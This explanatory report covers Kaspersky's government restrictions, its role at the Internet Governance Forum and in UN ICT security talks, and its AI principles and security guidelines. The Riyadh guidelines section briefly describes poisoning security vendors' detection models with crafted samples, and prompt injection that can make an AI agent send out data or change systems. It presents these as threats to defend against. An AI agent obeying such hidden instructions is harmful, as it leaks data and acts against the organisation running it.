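# Kaspersky in UN and multistakeholder forums on cybersecurity and AI governance

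## The company, the restrictions on it and the forums it takes part in

Kaspersky is a cybersecurity company that Eugene Kaspersky and several colleagues founded in Moscow in 1997. It sells antivirus software to home users. Companies and governments also buy its network protection, reports on hacking groups, staff training and help after an attack. The US Commerce Department banned most of these products and services from the American market in 2024. *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) puts the company's reach at over 400 million users and 270,000 corporate clients. Kaspersky has sent proposals to the UN negotiations on the security of information and communications technologies (ICT, the UN's usual term for digital systems and networks) since 2020. It has run workshops on AI at the UN's Internet Governance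 Forum since 2023.

The company describes itself as global rather than Russian. In the Russian International Affairs Council's 2021 interview *Cyber Diplomacy at Kaspersky*, Anastasiya Kazakova, then the company's senior public affairs manager, said it had 33 offices in more than 30 countries besides its Russian headquarters. She said research and development was in Russia, while research teams and many other functions were elsewhere. The Commerce Department emphasized the company's ties to Russia in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024). It noted that a Russian company, AO Kaspersky Lab, holds the rights to the software, and that Eugene Kaspersky, the majority owner and chief executive, is a Russian national who lives in Russia. The two sides don't seem to dispute each other's facts, but they disagree about which ones should count.

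### What governments have restricted

Ukraine acted first. In September 2015 it put Kaspersky Lab on a sanctions list, which stopped state bodies from buying the company's software.

The United States followed in 2017. On 11 July the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors. On 13 September the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017), agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 to draw up a removal plan and 90 to start carrying it out.

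That order, set out in *BOD 17-01* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applied only to the executive branch. It exempted national security systems and certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and the company's threat intelligence and training services. Congress went further in the defence act for fiscal year 2018. From 1 October 2018, it barred the whole federal government from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part", which covers embedded code. The matching purchasing rule, *4.2002 Prohibition*, also bars contractors from supplying such products to the government and from using them to produce what they deliver under a contract. American households and private firms could still buy Kaspersky products.

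On 15 March 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned against Kaspersky's antivirus software and recommended replacing it, but did not ban it. Kaspersky asked the German courts to stop the warning and lost. Later that month, the US Federal Communications Commission added the company's security products to its list of equipment and services that threaten national security, which bars American carriers from spending federal telecoms subsidies on them. Canada removed Kaspersky from government-issued mobile devices in October 2023.

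In June 2024 the United States took three separate steps against the company in two days. People often confuse them. CISA, for example, later added a note to its page for the 2017 directive that describes the Commerce Department's sales ban as a decision to put the company on the Entity List.

The sales ban of 20 June 2024 covers cybersecurity products and services and antivirus software that Kaspersky designs, makes or supplies, in whole or in part, as well as other firms' products that contain Kaspersky software. From 20 July the company could sign no new agreements with Americans for these products and services. From 29 September it could no longer send updates to existing customers or operate the Kaspersky Security Network, the cloud service that gathers data on suspicious files from users' machines, in the United States. Resale also had to stop on that date. People could legally keep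 using the software, but the department told them they did so at their own risk.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted threat intelligence, security training and consulting from this ban where these are "purely informational or educational in nature", so CISA's note is wrong to describe the ban as "without exception". An American firm may therefore still buy a Kaspersky report on a hacking group. Kaspersky still announced that it would start closing its US operations on 20 July because they were no longer viable, according to International Trade Insights (2024), a trade-law blog.

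The Entity List entries, announced the same day, restrict what others may send to Kaspersky. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) names AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group in Russia and Kaspersky Labs Limited in the United Kingdom. Anyone who wants to export an item covered by US export rules to these companies needs a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

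On 21 June the Treasury imposed sanctions on twelve executives, including the chief operating officer, the chief legal officer and the chief technology officer. The sanctions freeze their property in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks* stated that it had not designated Kaspersky Lab, its parent or subsidiary companies, or its founder and chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky. Treasury rules also block any entity in which sanctioned people together own 50 percent or more, but this does not seem to apply to the company, because Eugene Kaspersky is the majority owner.

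Australia followed in February 2025, when its Department of Home Affairs told government entities to remove Kaspersky products from all their systems and devices by 1 April and to prevent new installations. This direction also did not apply to private users.

The shared reason for these measures is that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help Russian intelligence through software that has deep access to users' machines. In the Entity List notice, the United States went further and alleged that the company had cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities.

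On the day of the 2017 directive, Kaspersky (2017) answered that it "doesn't have inappropriate ties with any government" and called the allegations "completely unfounded". In June 2024, The Record reported, it again denied being beholden to any government and promised to pursue its legal options against the Commerce Department's measures. The 2017 wording covers the company's conduct and relationships but not what Russian law could require of it, which is the larger part of the governments' case.

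### How things stand in late 2026

In June 2026, Ukraine's state service for communications and information protection expanded its list of forbidden software and network equipment from 40 entries to 416 and added Kaspersky's antivirus to it (Сизов, 2026, *Держспецзв'язку розширила перелік забороненого програмного забезпечення та мережевого обладнання*). The list matters most for state bodies, local authorities and enterprises that handle state information.

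Foreign sales remain substantial despite this history, but their share of revenue has fallen. At the St Petersburg economic forum that same month, Eugene Kaspersky said exports made up about half of revenue, compared with 80% in the best export years, according to *Касперский* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

In September 2026 the Russian state outlet Vesti, citing the business publication RBC, reported that Kaspersky's Swiss, French and Czech subsidiaries had passed from its London holding company to one in Dubai, Investikas Holding Limited. *"Лаборатория Касперского" переводит зарубежные "дочки" в Дубай* (Кондратьева, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was changing from a vertically integrated holding to a "geographically diversified structure". The London company is one of the three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and the 2024 notice does not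 name the Dubai company. Whether this was the motive for the move is unknown. The move should not affect the American sales ban, which covers Kaspersky's affiliates, subsidiaries, parents and successors wherever they are based.

About two weeks later, on 11 October, many Kaspersky services began failing worldwide, including the customer portal, the VPN and the password manager. The company said the protection on users' own machines kept working. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reported that the failure followed drone attacks in Russia. If the attacks were the cause, customers abroad still depended on equipment in Russia for much more than research and development, which would cast doubt on the "global company" description.

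### The forums and their rules of entry

None of these restrictions determines who may speak at an international meeting. Each forum has its own rules for speakers, and the differences matter a great deal to a company under suspicion.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the easiest to enter. The UN has convened it every year since 2006, and anyone may register, whether from a government, company, university or campaign group. An advisory group appointed by the UN Secretary-General chooses the workshops from open proposals. The forum does not negotiate agreements, so its discussions are not binding. Kaspersky used it to present its principles for the use of AI in cybersecurity.

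The UN negotiations on ICT security are much harder to get into. They belong to the First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. From 2019 to 2021 and again from 2021 to 2025, they took place in the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to every member state. A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced it. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* lists an organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, a first substantive session planned for 20 to 24 July, and meetings of two smaller thematic groups from 7 to 11 December. A review conference is due every five years.

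Only states make decisions in this process, and they do so by consensus. Their reports are political commitments without the force of a treaty. All other participants, which the UN calls "stakeholders", need accreditation to attend and speak at formal sessions. Non-governmental organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council can get accreditation fairly directly. That status is only for non-profit bodies, so a company has to use the non-objection procedure, under which a single member state can keep an applicant out. Kaspersky was kept out this way in 2022.

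The rules for the thematic groups remain in dispute. At the March session, Canada and like-minded states argued that stakeholders may take part throughout the groups' discussions and that states may nominate experts to brief the groups. Iran replied that the accreditation rules apply there too, and Russia wanted member states to agree on outside briefers case by case. On this question, Russia, Kaspersky's home country, is arguing for less access for companies, which is unlikely to help Kaspersky.

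Much of the discussion in these forums concerns the UN cyber norms. A group of government experts agreed the eleven norms in 2015, and the General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. Under the norms, states should, among other things, avoid damaging one another's critical infrastructure, protect the integrity of the ICT supply chain and encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws. The norms are voluntary and addressed to states, so a company cannot sign or break them and can only advise on how to put them into practice. States still disagree on whether to add new norms or first implement the existing ones, and in July 2025 they declined to adopt a voluntary implementation checklist.

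The Geneva Dialogue discusses how companies and other non-state actors should help carry out the norms. Switzerland sponsors it, and DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese training and research organisation, runs it. Companies, technical bodies, researchers and civil society groups take part, and no foreign government can veto their participation. They discuss what a given norm should mean for, say, a software vendor, and the organisers publish the results as non-binding guidance.

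The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is the only body covered here that can produce binding law. Its treaties, such as those on radio frequencies, bind the states that join them. Companies cannot vote on these treaties, but with their own government's approval they can join as paying "sector members" and work on technical standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law. For a firm based in Moscow, getting that approval is much easier than entering a forum where any UN member can block it by objecting. Kaspersky lists both the ITU and the Geneva Dialogue among its memberships in its sustainability report.

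### The company's diplomacy team

In 2021, Kazakova told the Russian International Affairs Council that the team behind this activity had seven people, who handled public affairs for the company in all its regions and had diplomacy as only one of their tasks. They belonged to the CEO's office, under Oleg Abdurashitov, and took their priorities directly from him and Eugene Kaspersky. (Treasury's list of twelve includes the head of corporate communications but not Abdurashitov.) The team missed the start of the OEWG in 2019 because nobody was free. After another colleague joined, Kazakova proposed working on cyber diplomacy, and her manager agreed to try it.

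When the interviewer asked whether the company's troubles in the United States had prompted the effort, Kazakova did not explicitly deny it, but pointed to the UN process, which had given companies no established way to contribute before 2019. In *Cyber diplomats are the key to enhanced cyber-stability*, she also gave a commercial reason, which is that security firms find it harder to prevent attacks and respond in time when countries protect critical infrastructure under conflicting rules. Both explanations are plausible, and neither rules out the interviewer's suggestion.

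She also said that the company had expertise in cybersecurity research but none in international law, so it would leave the question of how that law applies online to states.

Kazakova said in 2021 that, among companies with real expertise in cybersecurity research, "it's just Microsoft and us on all platforms". She said Microsoft had a "huge team" and an office at the UN, and she thought Apple and Google were absent altogether. This was one employee's impression, and she expected other firms to join soon. Her interviewer added that Kaspersky was the only non-governmental participant in the OEWG with Russian roots.

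## AI principles and guidelines at the Internet Governance Forum

Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's public affairs director for Europe, writes in *The IGF* that the company's regular work at the forum began in 2021 with a workshop on human augmentation, the use of implants and other devices to extend what the body can do. Kaspersky first presented work on AI there at a workshop in Kyoto in October 2023, where it proposed six ethical principles for AI in security products. In Riyadh in December 2024, it presented security guidelines for organisations that build on other people's AI models. The Kyoto workshop better shows what a company can gain from the forum, because there is a public record of every stage.

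### Getting onto the Kyoto programme

The forum received 434 workshop proposals for 2023, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshop Proposals* (2023). Its secretariat rejected 36 that did not meet the minimum criteria. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshop Submission and Review Process* (2023) required proposers to have at least three provisionally confirmed speakers, not all of one gender, and to have filed a report on any recent workshop of their own. Members of the forum's advisory group then scored the other 398 on topic, content, policy questions, plans to involve the audience, and diversity. In July they considered the balance of topics and accepted 80. Kaspersky's workshop is number 33 in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Workshops* (2023).

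An acceptance rate of one in five is fairly selective. But none of the criteria concerned a proposer's ownership or standing with governments, so the American and German measures against Kaspersky had no formal bearing on the result.

The Internet Governance Forum's page for the workshop *Ethical principles for the use of AI in cybersecurity* (2023) lists four speakers from four UN regional groups, but only one seems to have had no previous tie to Kaspersky or the session. She was Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, who headed a Moroccan AI research centre. Noushin Shabab was a security researcher at Kaspersky. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, who taught cybersecurity law at the University of Bremen, had helped organise the session. Anastasiya Kazakova, who spoke for DiploFoundation under the label "civil society", had been on Kaspersky's diplomacy team two years earlier. The moderator, the online moderator,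 the rapporteur and the other three organisers all worked for Kaspersky.

The proposal contained five draft principles and three policy questions. One question was which measures would put the principles into practice "and make them verifiable". By October there were six principles, mainly because the company had split "openness and readiness for dialogue" off from transparency.

### The six principles

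Kaspersky presented the final text, *Principles of ethical use of AI systems in cybersecurity*, at the workshop on 11 October and invited other security companies to follow it. In its announcement, Kaspersky (2023) described the principles as both an account of its own practice and guidance for the industry. They concern the kind of machine learning that antivirus firms have used for many years, in which a model learns from known files to tell malicious files from harmless ones.

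The first principle is transparency. Kaspersky promises to tell customers that its products use AI, to explain how, and to make its systems "interpretable to the maximum extent possible". Customers and other interested parties can inspect code and development processes at its Transparency Centers, part of its Global Transparency Initiative. These inspections provide a real check, but Kaspersky sets no minimum level of interpretability that an inspector could find it had failed to meet.

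The second principle is safety, which here mostly means resistance to attackers who try to fool the model. The company commits to security audits specific to machine learning, "red-teaming" (paying people to attack its own systems), minimal use of third-party training data, and several layers of protection so that one model's mistake does not decide the outcome. It also prefers models that run in its cloud to models on customers' machines, presumably because an attacker can study a local copy at leisure. Running models in the cloud sends more data to the company's servers, which won't reassure the governments that restrict its products.

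The third principle, human control, is that specialists monitor the automated systems continuously and correct them where necessary. This means supervising the system as a whole, because people couldn't approve every verdict. Genie Gan, the Kaspersky executive who moderated in Kyoto, said the company finds more than 400,000 new malicious files a day, nearly five a second. The principle gives no figure for how much supervision is enough.

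Under the privacy principle, Kaspersky commits to limiting the personal data it processes, anonymising or pseudonymising it "wherever possible", and protecting what it keeps. EU data protection law already requires much of this, and regulators can investigate compliance independently.

In the fifth principle, "developed for cybersecurity", Kaspersky promises to use AI "solely for defensive purposes". This is the most consequential of the six principles, given the American allegations against the company. It is also the hardest to check, because a visitor who reads an antivirus product's source code learns what that product does but not what else the company does with its models.

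The last principle is openness to dialogue, including in the IGF and the UN negotiations on ICT security. Outsiders can see that Kaspersky follows this principle because it regularly takes part in these forums.

### What the panel questioned

Gan opened with two audience polls. According to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, 62% thought AI would strengthen protection and 20% thought it would weaken it. On regulation, 63% wanted lawmakers to update existing cybersecurity rules, 38% wanted regulation as heavy as that for generative AI, and nobody chose voluntary principles alone. These shares would fit a vote of eight or sixteen people, so they are weak evidence. The session report presented the results as more uniform than they were, saying that participants "agreed" that AI benefits cybersecurity and favoured adding AI provisions to existing rules over creating specific new ones.

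Kipker argued against special AI rules for cybersecurity. He said European law already requires "state of the art" protection without naming technologies, and defenders can use AI to provide it. Attacks that use AI are already crimes under existing law. He thought the remaining problem, keeping AI systems secure during development, belonged in general AI legislation such as the EU's AI Act. He also thought self-regulation was not enough and that supervisory authorities needed more money and staff, because the likelihood of detection deters violations better than the severity of the penalty.

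Kazakova was more favourable to self-regulation, but she asked who would exercise human control, since developers, policymakers and academics might all claim the final say. She also doubted that transparency by itself makes anyone safer. She suggested extending the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, to AI, so that companies would document their data sources and methods. Gan replied that Kaspersky already produces such lists for its software. This came closer than anything else said in Kyoto to answering the question about verification in the proposal.

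El Fallah Seghrouchni said that people who consent to share their data believe they understand what they have agreed to, but most know too little about the technology to understand it. If she is right, telling customers that a product uses AI achieves less than the transparency principle implies.

The sharpest objection came from a participant on the floor, who said that attackers don't care about ethics, so a defender who responds with "ethical AI" may be at a disadvantage. Kazakova mainly discussed whether victims may hack their attackers back, which most countries forbid, and said that this was work for the police. She did not really address whether a defender who keeps a human in charge can act as fast as an attacker who doesn't.

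No speaker proposed changing the text of any principle. In a final poll, the audience was asked to rank all six, and Michels reported that no priority had emerged. Gan promised an "impulse paper" reflecting the discussion, and the company said it would develop its principles further. In September 2025, the company still linked to the October 2023 file.

The session report ends with two calls to action. The first is for an international discussion among all stakeholders on ethical principles for AI in cybersecurity, perhaps in the IGF's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group that works between the yearly meetings. The second is for risk-based regulation of AI and international governance standards. Gan mentioned only the first when she closed the session. The second may be partly based on the comments of Kipker, who had called the AI Act's risk classes a good first approach.

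### From the session report to the Kyoto Messages

After each annual meeting, the IGF publishes "Messages", a summary of points from the sessions. Michels wrote that some of workshop 33's results went into the Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023), and the wording of the passage he quoted from the cybersecurity chapter supports his claim.

| Workshop 33 report | Kyoto Messages |
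|---|---|
| AI "can make important contributions" to cybersecurity and resilience | AI "may offer ways of strengthening" them |
| "its use must be responsible and sustainable" | "that use must be responsible and sustainable" |
| Principles help users "understand, assess and consider" AI components | Principles can help developers and users "understand, assess and consider" the technologies |
| Human control, transparency, safety and privacy are "of utmost importance" | Principles should emphasise the same four, in the same order |
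| An international multistakeholder discussion "is needed" | Principles "are best developed in global multistakeholder discussions" |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, but its significance depends on how the Messages are produced. For the following year's edition, the Internet Governance Forum's *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024), organisers supplied their own takeaways and calls to action, which the secretariat turned into a draft for public comment. The Kyoto process seems to have been similar, since organisers there had to submit takeaways within two hours of the session. Kaspersky ran the workshop and supplied the rapporteur, and the IGF's editors softened the resulting text and published it without naming the company or linking to its principles. The document also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of the UN Secretariat.

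The defensive-use promise does not appear in the Messages. It was already missing from the workshop's takeaways, which kept only four principles. The AI chapter of the Messages includes a call to move on from writing ethical principles to "operationalizing AI governance", which is roughly what Kaspersky tried to do next.

### The Riyadh guidelines

The company had a bigger presence at the 2024 meeting, six months after the American sales ban. Kaspersky (2024) announced beforehand that Eugene Kaspersky would give a keynote, and he also sat on a high-level panel about children's rights online. Michels's *Kaspersky at the 19th Annual Meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* describes the AI session and company workshops on protecting children online and on standards for resilient digital infrastructure.

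Workshop 31, on 18 December, introduced the "Guidelines for Secure Development and Deployment of AI Systems". Kaspersky's *Guidelines for the safe deployment of AI systems* (2024) lists three contributors from outside the company: Allison Wylde, a member of the IGF's AI policy network; Melodena Stephens, a professor at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai; and Sergio Mayo Macías of the Technological Institute of Aragon in Spain. The panel consisted of these three contributors and Yuliya Shlychkova, Kaspersky's vice president for public affairs.

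The guidelines address a gap that the organisers saw in existing standards, which mostly concern the makers of large models or general risk management, although far more organisations adapt a finished model than build one. Shlychkova said the aim was a short list of actions that would make such users "at least 80% more secure", but she gave no basis for the figure.

The session report in the Internet Governance Forum's *Cybersecurity in AI* (2024) lists nine requirements. The following details come from Kaspersky's release (2024) and Shlychkova's presentation.

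1. Awareness and training: managers should know which AI services their staff use, and staff should learn how attackers exploit them. Shlychkova worried about employees who paste confidential material into ChatGPT without their employer's knowledge.
2. Threat modelling and risk assessment: before deployment, the organisation works out who might attack or misuse the system and how. The company suggests established methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat.
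3. Infrastructure security: the organisation encrypts data, divides its network into separate zones, logs and limits access, and requires two-factor authentication.
4. Supply chain and data security: it vets the suppliers of models and data. Where a popular model is unavailable, companies often reach it through intermediaries, some of them unreliable. The guidelines also recommend safetensors, a file format that holds a model's numbers without any code that could run on loading.
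5. Testing and validation: the organisation tests the model on realistic cases from its own industry, watches for changes in the incoming data, and keeps an earlier version to return to.
6. Vulnerability reporting: outsiders need a public way to report security flaws and bias.
7. Defence against attacks specific to machine learning: these include poisoned training data, inputs that fool the model, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.
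8. Regular updates and maintenance: AI libraries need patches like any other software.
9. Compliance with international standards: the organisation audits its systems against laws such as the AI Act.

Shlychkova gave an example of poisoning from her own industry, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript. Security companies train their detection models on suspicious files they collect. She said that an attacker had for some time been sending in samples built to a particular logic. The models would learn incorrectly from these samples and then fail to react when the attacker released the real malware. She did not name the attacker or the campaign.

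Several of the nine requirements could interrupt such an attack at different points. Checks on where data comes from could keep the samples out of the training set. Anomaly detection might flag a cluster of oddly similar files. If the poisoned model reached testing, a separate set of trusted files could expose its blind spot, and the company could go back to the earlier version. None of these measures is certain to work, since a patient attacker will try to make the samples look ordinary.

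The panel was more sceptical in Riyadh than in Kyoto, even though it had helped with the document. Wylde doubted that countries could ever harmonise their AI rules because their cultures differ, but she thought common guidelines were a useful step. Stephens also pointed to geopolitical fragmentation. In its call to action, the workshop nevertheless asked governments to work towards harmonised security standards.

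Stephens also questioned the value of audits and human review. She said nobody can employ enough people to check ten million queries a day, so companies check a sample and sometimes report only one type of error. She also cited a report on Lavender, a military targeting system whose human reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. This also bears on Kaspersky's principle of human control, because a human reviewer can lack the time to think. Shlychkova said that at Kaspersky, several models check one another and human experts oversee them.

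An audience member whose firm works on AI security said that the same request can produce different answers, so flaws that seem fixed come back. He added that companies refuse to accept reports of bias as vulnerabilities. Shlychkova agreed with much of this and said that acceptance would take time.

Michels wrote that the Riyadh Messages also "feature Kaspersky's input", but this time he quoted no passage. The Messages' chapters on AI and critical infrastructure include general lines about common standards and baseline security, which could have come from any of several sessions. Nothing in those chapters resembles workshop 31's report as closely as the Kyoto passage resembles workshop 33's.

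### Europe and the question of uptake

Kaspersky also signed the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the AI Act. Kaspersky (2025) announced this on 13 January 2025, while Euro Security's *Kaspersky calls for greater transparency in the use of artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the signature to 2024. *Over 100 Companies Commit to EU AI Pact* (Pingen, 2024) reports that signatories pledge to develop an AI governance strategy, identify their high-risk AI systems and promote AI literacy among staff. More than 230 companies have signed, according to the European Commission.

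After the Riyadh meeting, Michels wrote that Kaspersky intended to contribute to the June 2025 IGF in Norway. A few days after the Norway meeting, the company promoted both AI documents at its conference in Madrid.

There is little evidence that others have adopted the principles or guidelines. In Riyadh, Shlychkova had hoped that governments would adapt the guidelines and promote them nationally, as Britain and Germany do with basic cybersecurity advice. Kaspersky's September 2025 release named no government or rival firm that had adopted either text, though it had good reason to mention any that had. The company also posted the principles on a European Commission discussion platform to ask for feedback, but this does not imply the Commission's endorsement. The most favorable outside coverage came from Digital Watch's *IGF 2023* (2023), which named the Kyoto workshop one of its top picks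 of the day, but DiploFoundation, which employs Kazakova, runs Digital Watch.

### AI agents

By late 2026 attackers were using AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without asking a person at each one. The Kyoto principles deal with models that sort files and flag odd behaviour, and don't mention agents. They also assume that an expert will have time to correct a mistake. A defender facing an agent that tries one route after another within minutes will want software that also acts by itself, for example by cutting a machine off from the network. The principles allow autonomous operation under supervision, but give no guidance on which actions a system may take before human review, which is roughly what the questioner in Kyoto asked about.

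The Riyadh guidelines have aged better. An attacker's agent still needs an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a badly divided network, and the ordinary measures in the guidelines deal with all of these. The guidelines also cover prompt injection, a central danger for organisations that run their own agents, because a hidden instruction can make an agent send data or change a system, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Kaspersky's summaries of the guidelines lack advice on which tools an agent may use, whose permissions it holds and when it must stop for approval. Stephens came close to the subject in Riyadh when she warned that most internet traffic is now between pieces of code, with a possible weakness in every connection. Kaspersky has since published separate advice on securing a company's AI agents.

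## Entry to the UN negotiations on ICT security

Kaspersky joined the UN negotiations on ICT security in spring 2020, when the pandemic temporarily removed the need for accreditation. The first OEWG had held one in-person meeting for companies and campaign groups, in New York in late 2019, but Kaspersky missed it. Kazakova told the Russian International Affairs Council that accreditation had until then been cumbersome and that many organisations were unhappy at being turned away. When the talks moved online, the UN could not hold official sessions over Webex, so some sessions counted as "informal". The Chair also posted an early draft of the group's report on its website and invited anyone to comment.

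By mid-2021 the company had made these contributions:

- In spring 2020 it commented on the early draft, and in the summer it sent a second set of comments.
- In September 2020 it sent technical suggestions for putting some of the 2015 norms into practice. Nobody had asked for these. Kazakova wrote to the OEWG's support team to find out whether the company could submit them.
- In November 2020 it co-hosted a session of Let's Talk Cyber, a series it organised with Australia, Egypt, Canada, France and others. The session was about how states should continue their talks after the OEWG.
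- From late 2020 to May 2021 it ran Community Talks on Cyber Diplomacy, five podcast-like discussions with diplomats, technical experts, academics and officials from Europol and INTERPOL.
- It commented again on the final draft of the report, which states adopted in March 2021.

Kaspersky's *Submission on ‘Responsible state behaviour in cyberspace’*, which bears the company's Moscow address, was a response to a public consultation by Australia. The Australian delegation then passed key contributions from companies and NGOs, including Kaspersky's, to the OEWG.

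Kazakova said the company's malware researchers checked whether the proposals in her drafts were realistic. Diplomats did not always understand why a security firm was making such proposals. She recalled an Italian who asked what the company meant by cyber diplomacy and "why do you need all this?"

Kaspersky had no special access. More than 100 non-governmental organisations contributed to the first OEWG, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rocky Road to Cyber Norms at the United Nations*. Kazakova expected the number to fall sharply if the UN returned to meeting only in person. But her interviewer noted that Andrey Krutskikh, Russia's chief negotiator, had said in April 2021 that Russia wanted business representatives in a working group of the next OEWG.

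### The 2022 accreditation round

The second OEWG began work in 2021, but its members agreed on rules for admitting outsiders only in April 2022. For companies and others without consultative status, the non-objection procedure worked like this:

1. The organisation applied to the UN Secretariat. Media Rights Agenda gives the 2022 deadline as 24 May.
2. The Secretariat sent the list of applicants to all member states.
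3. Any state could tell the Chair that it objected to an applicant. It could give a general reason, but didn't have to.
4. The Chair shared what he had received with any member state that asked.
5. Applicants without an objection got in, and the others did not.

States had urged one another to use the procedure "judiciously". Accreditation let an organisation speak during the meetings and post formal comments on the group's website. SC Media reported that unaccredited organisations could speak only afterwards, usually when many delegates had left.

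The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected* says that dozens of applicants for accreditation learned on 30 June 2022 that a state had vetoed them. The Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies, was one of those applicants. CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* reports that 54 of 86 applicants succeeded, in addition to 17 organisations with consultative status. The 32 unsuccessful applicants included Kaspersky, Microsoft, the British think tank Chatham House and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), whose members respond to cyberattacks. They also included the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), which trains Russian diplomats, and a law institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

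Russia and Ukraine issued most of the vetoes. According to *Consensus, multilateralism, and cyber peace* (Pytlak, 2022), Ukraine objected to a small number of Russia-based groups because it believed they had a relationship with the Russian government. Russia objected to the others and gave no reason.

None of these accounts names the state that objected to Kaspersky. It was very probably Ukraine, which had sanctioned the company since 2015 and was by then four months into Russia's full-scale invasion. This also fits the count in *Developments in governance of cyberspace and the impact of the war*, where Saalman attributes 27 vetoes to Russia, leaving five by other states. If Ukraine did object, its stated reason applies much better to MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's own university, than to Kaspersky, a private company that denies such ties. It is unknown whether Ukraine had a more specific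 objection to Kaspersky.

Saalman thinks Ukraine's appeals to technology companies for help after the invasion contributed to Russian and Chinese objections to outsiders in the OEWG. Several companies gave that help, including Microsoft, so this would explain the veto on Microsoft better than the one on FIRST. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a Berlin think tank that Russia had also blocked, told SC Media that people regard incident responders as apolitical and very technical.

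In December 2022 the Russian Federation (2022) complained that some countries were blocking organisations merely because of where they came from. The complaint roughly matched the results, since the organisations Ukraine vetoed were largely based in Russia or aligned with it. But Russia had vetoed about five times as many applicants as Ukraine, mostly Western ones by Paulus's account, and had not explained why.

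### What remained open to Kaspersky

Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, who chaired the second OEWG, also held informal meetings with stakeholders, and the veto did not apply to these meetings. Shlychkova and Ochepovsky write in *Open-Ended Working Group on ICT 2021-2025*, Kaspersky's review of the process, that the company "actively participated in engagements under the Group's aegis", most notably Gafoor's informal dialogue. There it presented its positions on supply-chain risk, responsible use of AI and the role of the private sector.

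The two authors do not claim that Kaspersky spoke at a formal session, so their account is accurate. But they do not mention the 2022 veto, and a reader who knew nothing else would probably think the company had been closer to the negotiations than it was. Outsiders may also find it hard to check what anyone said in such meetings. The Internet Society's *UN Global Mech ICT- 2nd Chair informal dialogue w/ stakeholders* (2026), an invitation to a later dialogue in the same format, says that no recording will be published.

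Shlychkova and Ochepovsky also list Kaspersky as a contributor to the negotiations on a UN cybercrime convention and to the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on digital cooperation. Kaspersky's detailed submission on the draft convention is public.

### The company's three principles for stakeholders

The review ends with three principles for outside participation in the Global Mechanism:

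- **Supplementary role:** states set the framework and make policy, while companies and others contribute to the discussion so that decisions are practical.
- **Practical expertise:** stakeholders concentrate on specific problems and supply the knowledge that member states request.
- **Political neutrality:** approval to contribute to the thematic groups depends "solely" on competence and the ability to give useful expert help.

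The first two would change little, because states had already agreed in July 2025, in rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, that stakeholders would have a "strictly consultative" role, keep to technical and relevant matters and refrain from politicising issues. Approving stakeholders on competence alone would be a real change, because a state can now object for any reason or none. It would also benefit Kaspersky more than most companies, since governments that distrust Kaspersky seldom question its technical ability.

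Russia's criteria sound similar. Its 2022 statement listed professionalism, technical expertise, respect for the group's mandate and readiness for "depoliticized dialogue". But Russia decides for itself who is political. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, Russia told the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026 that all the organisations it had blocked engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or in propaganda. Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack, which is ordinary work for many security researchers. If states applied Kaspersky's principle literally, they would have to admit many of the groups that Russia, the company's home country, keeps out.

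The EU wants states to object to applicants sparingly and explain their objections, but it considers more than an applicant's competence. In 2026 it vetoed one applicant, the Russian cybersecurity firm Positive Technologies, and published its reasons. Estonia, speaking for the EU, said the firm's parent group held a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and that the firm supported government clients including the FSB. It argued that the UN should not give a platform to entities whose "activities or affiliations" undermine security in cyberspace. An objection to Kaspersky could rest on similar grounds, regardless of its researchers' expertise in malware.

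Civil society groups are closer to Kaspersky on how states should judge applicants. Before states settled the rules, the *Position Statement* by interface, a Berlin think tank, called for objecting states to give specific reasons. It also backed a proposal by Canada and Chile, supported by 41 states, for a majority vote as a last resort. The final rules included neither idea. In July 2026, Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* asked for "transparent, objective and consistent criteria". More than 30 organisations and experts signed it, including Microsoft but not Kaspersky.

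The signatories, however, want a larger role than Kaspersky proposes. They argue that plenary meetings shape policy and that outside advice matters far less once states have negotiated an outcome. Many also raise subjects that governments may not have asked about. Access Now, a digital rights group, used its speaking time in July to discuss commercial spyware and internet shutdowns. A rule that stakeholders should supply the expertise that states request suits a security vendor better than a group that criticises states.

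### The Global Mechanism's first round

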